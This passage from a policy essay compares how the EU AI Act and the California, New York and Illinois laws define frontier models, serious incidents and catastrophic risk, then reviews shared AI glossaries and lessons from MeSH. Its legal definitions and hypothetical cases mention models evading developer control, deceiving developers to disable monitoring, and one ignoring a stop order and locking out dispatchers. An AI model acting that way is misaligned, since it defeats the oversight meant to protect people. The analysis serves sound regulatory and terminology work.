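The term "foundation model" has also spread between jurisdictions. SB 53 defines it as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". This is close to the European Parliament's wording of June 2023, but the final EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead, so someone comparing only the terms in the two laws could miss the connection.

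Numerical thresholds also become outdated. Maas cites American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which began with a threshold of 195 million operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to change the threshold six times in a decade, and the controls still became less effective. If the largest training runs quadruple in size each year, a threshold that covers only the largest run today will be 64 times (4<sup>3</sup>) smaller than the largest run in three years, and will cover many models that are no longer exceptional.

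The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities rises with the best models, while its 10<sup>25</sup> compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. A model from 2024 may therefore still be above the threshold but far behind the best models of 2026. Its provider could reasonably argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though it can help with a weapon as much as before. Maas makes this objection to relative definitions of "frontier" in general, and thinks fixed lists of dangerous abilities would stay useful for longer. But those lists need reliable tests, and people disagree about how to build such tests.

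From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the legal definitions of "frontier model" and two related terms. It has to consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. The department can't change the definitions itself, so even a better numerical threshold would need a new law.

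### A list of outcomes: "serious incident" and "catastrophic risk"

The third technique is to list the results that trigger a duty. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list includes property and environmental damage, which the draft risk standard's definition of "harm" mostly leaves out.

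The American laws start from a much larger harm. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
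- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could easily get elsewhere. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition, as does SB 315 in Illinois, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York changes are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which became law on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, is less exact than the Illinois Act. It includes "fraud" in the list of crimes, but the Act names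 only theft by false pretence, which is one kind of fraud.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second is someone accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury. The third is losing control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

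| Law | Deaths and injuries | Property damage | Causal wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | one death, or serious harm to one person's health | "serious harm", with no figure | "directly or indirectly leads to" | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California | catastrophic risk: more than 50 people; weights or loss of control: one | catastrophic risk: more than $1 billion | "materially contribute to" (risk); "results in" (weights); "causing" (loss of control) | 15 days after discovery |
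| New York | as in California | as in California | as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
| Illinois | as in California | as in California | as in California | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

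The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. Suppose that on 1 March engineers have good evidence of an incident, but they confirm it only on 12 March. The developer would have to report it by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 12 March and has until 27 March to report it.

The threshold of 50 deaths is a political choice. A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 listed the threshold as more than 100 deaths, and the committee's later analysis listed it as more than 50. New York's original bill used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

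The amendment lowered the casualty figure in New York's definition, which on its own would make the law stricter, but it also narrowed what developers must report. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the original bill covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including the release of a model's weights. Now developers must report a theft of weights only if someone gets hurt or it leads to a catastrophe.

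Even exact figures leave many cases unclear. If someone uses a model's advice to poison 60 people in six cities over a month, the poisonings could count as one incident or six. If a biological attack could have killed thousands but injures only 20, a lawyer could argue either way about whether a catastrophic risk has "materialised". "Materially contribute" is even vaguer. A model that writes every step of an attack contributes materially, and one that corrects the spelling in the attacker's notes does not. A judge would have to decide whether a model contributes materially if it saves an expert two weeks of work.

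SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" twice. Under the definition in its reporting chapter, interference with a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition in its whistleblower chapter, which helps determine which employees are protected, also includes interference that results in property damage or loss. A theft of weights that causes only financial loss could therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower definition but not the reporting one. Qualifiers such as "critical safety incident (reporting)" would at least warn readers that the term has two meanings.

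### One incident under four laws

Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and offers it in New York, Illinois and Europe. A French firm uses the model in software that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service in Lyon. During a heatwave in July 2028, the software classifies heatstroke as a minor complaint. Ambulances arrive hours late, 12 people die and 48 suffer serious injuries.

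In the EU this is a serious incident. Ranking emergency calls is a high-risk use, and the rules for such uses should apply by then. As the system's provider, the French firm must report the incident to the French authorities within ten days of becoming aware of the deaths. The ambulance service must inform the firm immediately. The Californian company must separately send relevant information to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, because its model is above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

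Probably nobody has to report in the three states. The 60 victims exceed the threshold of 50, and none of the laws requires the harm to occur in the state. But the model did not help with a weapon, evade control or commit one of the listed crimes. A human whose carelessness killed people might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list. "Loss of control" is undefined, but it hardly fits software that the dispatchers could have switched off.

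Small changes to the facts produce different results:

| What happens | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The software misjudges calls; 60 people die or suffer serious injuries | probably no report | French firm and Californian company report |
| The model ignores an order to stop and locks the dispatchers out; one patient dies | Californian company reports | both report |
| A thief copies the model's weights; nobody is hurt | no report | probably not a serious incident, unless the theft counts as serious harm to property |
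| In normal use, the model deceives its developer to disable monitoring, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk; nobody is hurt | Californian company reports | no serious incident, unless it breaches fundamental-rights obligations |

The first and last rows give opposite results because the laws have different purposes. The EU definition suits a product regulator that wants to know about every death. The American definition suits an emergency agency that wants early warning of a model its developer can't control, but it doesn't require a report of an ordinary error that kills dozens of people. A company that sells in both places can't use one definition in place of the other.

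In California and New York, every frontier developer has to report, but only "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face civil penalties for failing to do so. New York's rules apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

### No ruling yet on these definitions

As of early December 2026, no public court ruling or enforcement action appears to have depended on any of these definitions. The main official guidance is the Commission's text on "AI system". The laws are new, and only California's reporting duty is in force. Those in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a developer could already have decided that an event fell outside the definition without outsiders knowing. The state's first anonymised summary of reports is due from January 2027.

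In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) describes two references to the Court of Justice, C-806/24 and C-245/25, as the first he knows of that directly invoke the Act's main provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. Smith thought neither could yet succeed under Article 86.

The first case began with an unpaid phone bill in Bulgaria. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86. If the software only multiplies minutes by a price that people set, it would count as basic data processing under the guidelines, and the customer's argument would fail because the software would not meet the definition of "AI system". According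 to EU Law Radar, the second case includes a question about whether an expert's check of an automated result is a sufficient explanation.

A third reference, also from Bulgaria, concerns a definition more directly. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) reports that the national court asked whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data that an expert enters. The Court of Justice may first have to decide whether the program is an AI system. The guidelines suggest that it isn't if it only applies fixed equations of motion. If it learned from past accidents how drivers behave, the case for calling it an AI system is much stronger, but the court would still have to decide whether software that helps a judge establish the facts of a crash is high-risk.

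## Shared glossaries and the case for leaving terms open

Courts have hardly begun to interpret these definitions, and laws, standards and benchmarks often define the same term differently. Governments and industry groups have therefore also tried to agree on what the terms mean by publishing glossaries that anyone can use. In December 2023 a NIST official said it was "difficult, but really important" for people to understand terms such as "bias" in the same way, according to Defense One's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development* (2023).

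### The EU-US list

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) is a forum for officials from both sides. Its *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022) proposed shared terms as a basis for writing standards and assigning responsibilities. The council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* followed in May 2023 with 65 terms. Experts chose terms that were essential to a risk-based approach to AI and whose definitions would help the EU and the US cooperate. For many terms, they put a European definition beside an American one, then picked one or combined the two.

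The list marks 41 other terms as "pending" because legislators or other institutions were still defining them. It defines "safety" but not "risk" or "harm", the two terms engineers use to define it. "Incident" and "misuse" are also pending, as is "validation", although the list defines it.

The European side proposed defining "safety" in terms of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems. The American side proposed ISO's wording, under which an AI system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". The experts adopted the American version unchanged, so the final definition does not depend on whether the harm was accidental. They defined "trustworthy AI" by combining the EU expert group's account with NIST's seven characteristics, without explaining how the two relate.

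The list sorts its terms into five clusters, but these are not hierarchies of broader and narrower terms. For example, the "Trustworthy" cluster includes "chatbot" and "attack", although neither is a kind of trustworthiness.

In 2024, experts amended 24 terms and added 13 for the second edition of *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, after a public call drew 34 contributions. The edition also has a few "see also" links, for example from "bias" to "discrimination". The experts discarded comments on pending terms. They took the lack of comments on 24 original terms as evidence of "an emerging consensus", but this evidence is weak because people may not have read those entries. The edition still doesn't define "risk" or "harm". The experts took "deep fake" from the AI Act and could have taken "risk" too, since the Act also defines it.

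### NIST's glossary and its borrowers

*The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes a NIST glossary that collects the different meanings of each term, with the aim "not to declare one specific meaning". Work began in early 2022, and the glossary had about 500 terms by that autumn. The editors looked for definitions first in existing glossaries, standards and research papers, then in textbooks and on websites. The resulting glossary has 511 terms, of which 218 have at least two definitions. Each term has room for five definitions, with columns for legal definitions, synonyms, related terms and notes.

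This is close to a thesaurus, but the definitions lack qualifiers. Under "active learning", the glossary gives two definitions of a machine learning method and a third about students who discuss things in class. A reader can easily tell these apart. The five definitions of "artificial intelligence" are much more alike, and nothing shows which one suits a contract or a safety test.

In July 2026, NIST's *Glossary* page still described the spreadsheet as a beta version, with a final release to come. Others already rely on it:

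- The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes its definitions from NIST's unless it notes otherwise.
- HITRUST's *Glossary additions* draw many definitions from NIST for a private security certification, some with slight changes.
- The U.S. Department of Transportation credits NIST for its definition of "AI accountability", but leaves out the sense that applies to systems.
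- NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, from the US telecommunications agency, cites both NIST's glossary and the EU-US list for "accountability".

These are mostly other glossaries and guidance. Formal standards spread definitions much more forcefully. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines robustness in a way that no system can meet. European standards bodies adopted it "without any modification" in 2023, and the national bodies of 34 countries then had to do the same.

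### Lists for a particular job

MLCommons wrote a technical glossary for version 0.5 of its safety benchmark, the forerunner of AILuminate. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits, adapted some of those entries, including "benchmark" and "annotation", for its *Glossary of Terms*. This glossary has 26 terms, chosen because they were useful for the group's work on trust and safety, and many entries refer to others. It defines alignment as how well a system meets the objectives of users and service providers, including safety requirements. By this definition, a system is misaligned to the extent that it is unsafe, which is the overlap Khlaaf warned against.

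The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published about 50 terms with its Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It gives sources for many of them, most often ISO, but no links between terms. It lists three definitions of "risk" without qualifiers: probability combined with the size of the consequences, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the chance of harm. A company following the standard could therefore choose whichever suits it. In October 2025 the department published simpler guidance that updates the standard.

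None of these three lists covers all four of the terms that cause the most trouble:

| List | Safety | Alignment | Robustness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AI Alliance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Australia | no | no | no | yes |

The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) is meant for both people and software to use. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed Annex III of the proposed AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, and extracted the core concepts that together make a use high-risk, a method close to facet analysis. For example, a program for ranking job applicants combines a field (employment) with a purpose (selecting people). A company could record these separately and let software check whether Annex III lists the combination. Legislators changed Annex III before they passed the Act, so a vocabulary based on the proposal needs updating. No law or harmonised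 standard is known to use VAIR.

### "Accountability" in three lists

All three general lists define "accountability", but they describe different things:

| List | Who or what is accountable | What accountability involves |
|---|---|---|
| EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council | a person or organisation; in a "systems context", a system or action | accepting responsibility and disclosing results; for systems, being traceable to one entity |
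| AI Alliance | mainly the system | tracing behaviour to its causes; organisations' responsibility is a "related" need |
| Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources | whoever is answerable | answering for actions within a defined scope, with possible sanctions |

Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund that the airline's rules don't allow. Engineers trace the mistake to an outdated web page, but the airline refuses to pay and nobody faces any consequences. There is accountability in the AI Alliance's main sense, because the engineers found the cause, but not in the Australian sense, because nobody has to answer for the promise. On the EU-US list, the result depends on the context, because the chatbot's answer is traceable to the airline but the airline has not accepted responsibility.

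Glossary entries that credit the same source can still define a term differently. The Australian and EU-US entries both credit ISO, but only the Australian one mentions sanctions. The EU-US entry handles this problem best because it labels each sense of the term by context.

### How a taxonomy came ninth

In July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* ranked a standard taxonomy ninth among the most cost-effective projects in AI security. The agenda came mainly from researchers at Irregular, a security company, and RAND, a research institute. They interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 projects. Fourteen workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added more and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then scored the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts. The formula was

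cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Before averaging, the researchers converted the ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The taxonomy's average importance was 15.2. Only one set of ratings fits both this average and the published spread: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. The person who gave the 5 contributed 100 of the 152 total points. If that person had chosen 4, the average would have been 6.2 and the taxonomy's cost-effectiveness would have dropped from 0.51 to about 0.21. The next project, government background checks for sensitive staff, scored 0.48.

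The taxonomy had the tenth-highest score but moved up because the researchers listed a higher-scoring project, on audits, among the most important projects instead. The taxonomy was far from the top of that other list, where a national deterrence strategy led with an average of 46.9. The experts apparently saw clearer language as a fairly cheap project of moderate importance.

The ranking doesn't show that a taxonomy would prevent any harm, because participants only gave opinions and nobody tested a taxonomy. The formula also divides a project's benefit equally among everyone working on it. This may suit research on secure hardware, where another team usually helps a little, but another glossary can make things worse by adding one more set of definitions. The agenda warns against duplication and suggests testing whether proposed definitions improve people's understanding. Those tests would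 be a better basis for a ranking.

### The case for loose terms

One good argument against shared definitions is that agreement often depends on loose wording. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the AI Safety Summit's declaration, which Tasioulas criticised for stretching "safety". A definition exact enough for an inspector to use would have had to specify whether censorship or lost jobs count as harm, and some governments might then have refused to sign. Leaving "risk" and "harm" out of the EU-US list also made agreement easier.

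The case for leaving terms open is strong for declarations, which mainly commit governments to keep talking, but much weaker for documents that impose duties, because companies have to know what they must do to comply. Governments can sign a loosely worded declaration and still define its terms in each law or test that follows, but they risk mistaking the signatures for agreement on those definitions.

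Loose concepts can also help people work together without agreeing. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described this in a 1989 study of an early twentieth-century zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of the state's wildlife, trappers wanted to be paid, and the museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for his theories about evolution. They all worked with the same specimens and maps without having to agree on what these were for. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which are loosely defined in common use and more tightly defined within each group.

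"AI safety" may work in the same way. The term lets a railway engineer, a philosopher who studies extinction and a minister worried about fraud attend the same conference and learn from each other. If the organisers insisted on a single definition first, at least one of them would probably not attend.

But the museum's cooperation also depended on strict rules. Grinnell had collectors record where and when they caught each animal, because a specimen was of little use to him without that information. The study therefore supports using loose terms to bring people together and exact terms in the records they exchange. Qualifiers allow both, so the conference can keep the name "AI safety" while a test report uses "AI safety (system property)".

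Some organisations already record rival senses this way. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, gives three senses of "agent" and labels each by context: AI in general, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and large language models. A contract can then specify which sense applies. Unless the contract or a standard does so, a company can pick the easiest one, as with "risk" in the Australian list.

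Early definitions can also preserve mistakes. The EU-US list describes standards as "difficult to change", in an entry based partly on later work by Star with Geoffrey Bowker. The Australian list, for example, defines a "foundation model" as having "at least tens of billions of parameters", a phrase taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order was defining *dual-use* foundation models, and it also required that the models could pose serious security risks. The Australian list kept the size requirement but dropped the risk requirement, so a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters does not count as a foundation model. The entry did not change when the order was revoked in 2025.

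Regular revision can correct a shared glossary quickly. The first edition of the EU-US glossary described large language models as "generative or discriminatory". The usual technical term for models that sort things into classes is "discriminative", while "discriminatory" suggests prejudice. The second edition, less than a year later, removed the phrase. *Key terms for AI governance* (2023), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has also been updated several times. Revision is harder once other documents have copied a definition, because each copy needs its own correction. A date and a history note at least show readers which version they have.

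The hardest objection to answer is that whoever defines "safety" influences which research gets money and which companies face inspections. Six experts, three of them from NIST, wrote the second EU-US edition and decided which comments to take into account. The definition of "human-centric AI" draws on a book by one of the six, Gry Hasselbalch. This is normal, since experts tend to have written about their subject, but another panel could have chosen a different book.

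The EU-US experts published their names, the comments they received and, in the first edition, the definitions they rejected, so an outsider can see how the European account of safety disappeared. Recording rival senses of a term somewhat reduces the editors' power, although they still decide which senses to include. Leaving a term undefined passes that power to whoever applies it, often the company that tests its own product, and outsiders may find that company's choice of meaning harder to see than a published definition.

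### What medicine spends on its vocabulary

Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which the US National Library of Medicine has run since the 1960s, is an example of what a maintained vocabulary requires. It has about 30,000 headings, most with a short description, synonyms and links to related headings. A heading can appear in several places in the hierarchy, so cancers of the digestive system come under both cancers and digestive diseases. Articles in MEDLINE, the library's main database, typically get 10 to 15 headings each. Someone who searches for "heart attack" also finds articles that use only "myocardial infarction".

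The US National Library of Medicine revises MeSH, its vocabulary for indexing medical literature, every year. A heading can move within the hierarchy or get a new name, but its identification number stays the same, so software can still find it. New subjects can start as supplementary records, which are quicker to create. COVID-19 got such a record in early 2020 and became a full heading in the 2021 edition. An AI vocabulary could also give a new kind of attack a supplementary record first, and make it a full entry only once researchers had settled on a name.

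All this is expensive. Library researchers estimated in 2013 that indexing one article cost about $9.40. At a million articles a year, that would be more than $9 million, not counting the cost of editing the headings. Since 2022 software has assigned the headings, and people check some of the results. The software could learn from decades of articles that trained indexers had labelled, but AI safety has no comparable collection.

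Even trained indexers often disagree. Mark Funk and Carolyn Reid (1983), in *Indexing Consistency in MEDLINE*, compared 760 articles that the library had accidentally indexed twice. They measured consistency as

headings both indexers chose / all headings that either chose.

If two indexers each pick 12 headings and share 8, they have used 16 different headings between them, so their consistency is 8/16, or 50%. Funk and Reid found consistency of about 48% for main headings overall and 61% for those on an article's central subject. The figures are old, but they come from professionals who used a detailed vocabulary with written rules. People using a new AI glossary are unlikely to be more consistent at first.

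Headings for anatomy, organisms and drugs were also more common in the consistently indexed articles, while those for psychology and health care were more common in the inconsistent ones. "Safety" and "trustworthiness" are probably more like psychology and health care. An AI vocabulary might therefore start with more concrete subjects, such as types of attack or causes of incidents, where indexers are more likely to agree.

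MeSH also supports a large search service that would work badly without it. If the library stopped updating the headings, doctors and researchers would soon notice that their searches missed new work. No such service depends on any of the AI glossaries, so few people would notice if NIST's spreadsheet stayed in beta for another three years. The incident reports that California, New York and Illinois will collect could create a similar need for a shared AI vocabulary. Officials who want to count deceptive models or stolen weights across the three states will need the same headings in each state, and someone to decide which reports belong under each heading.
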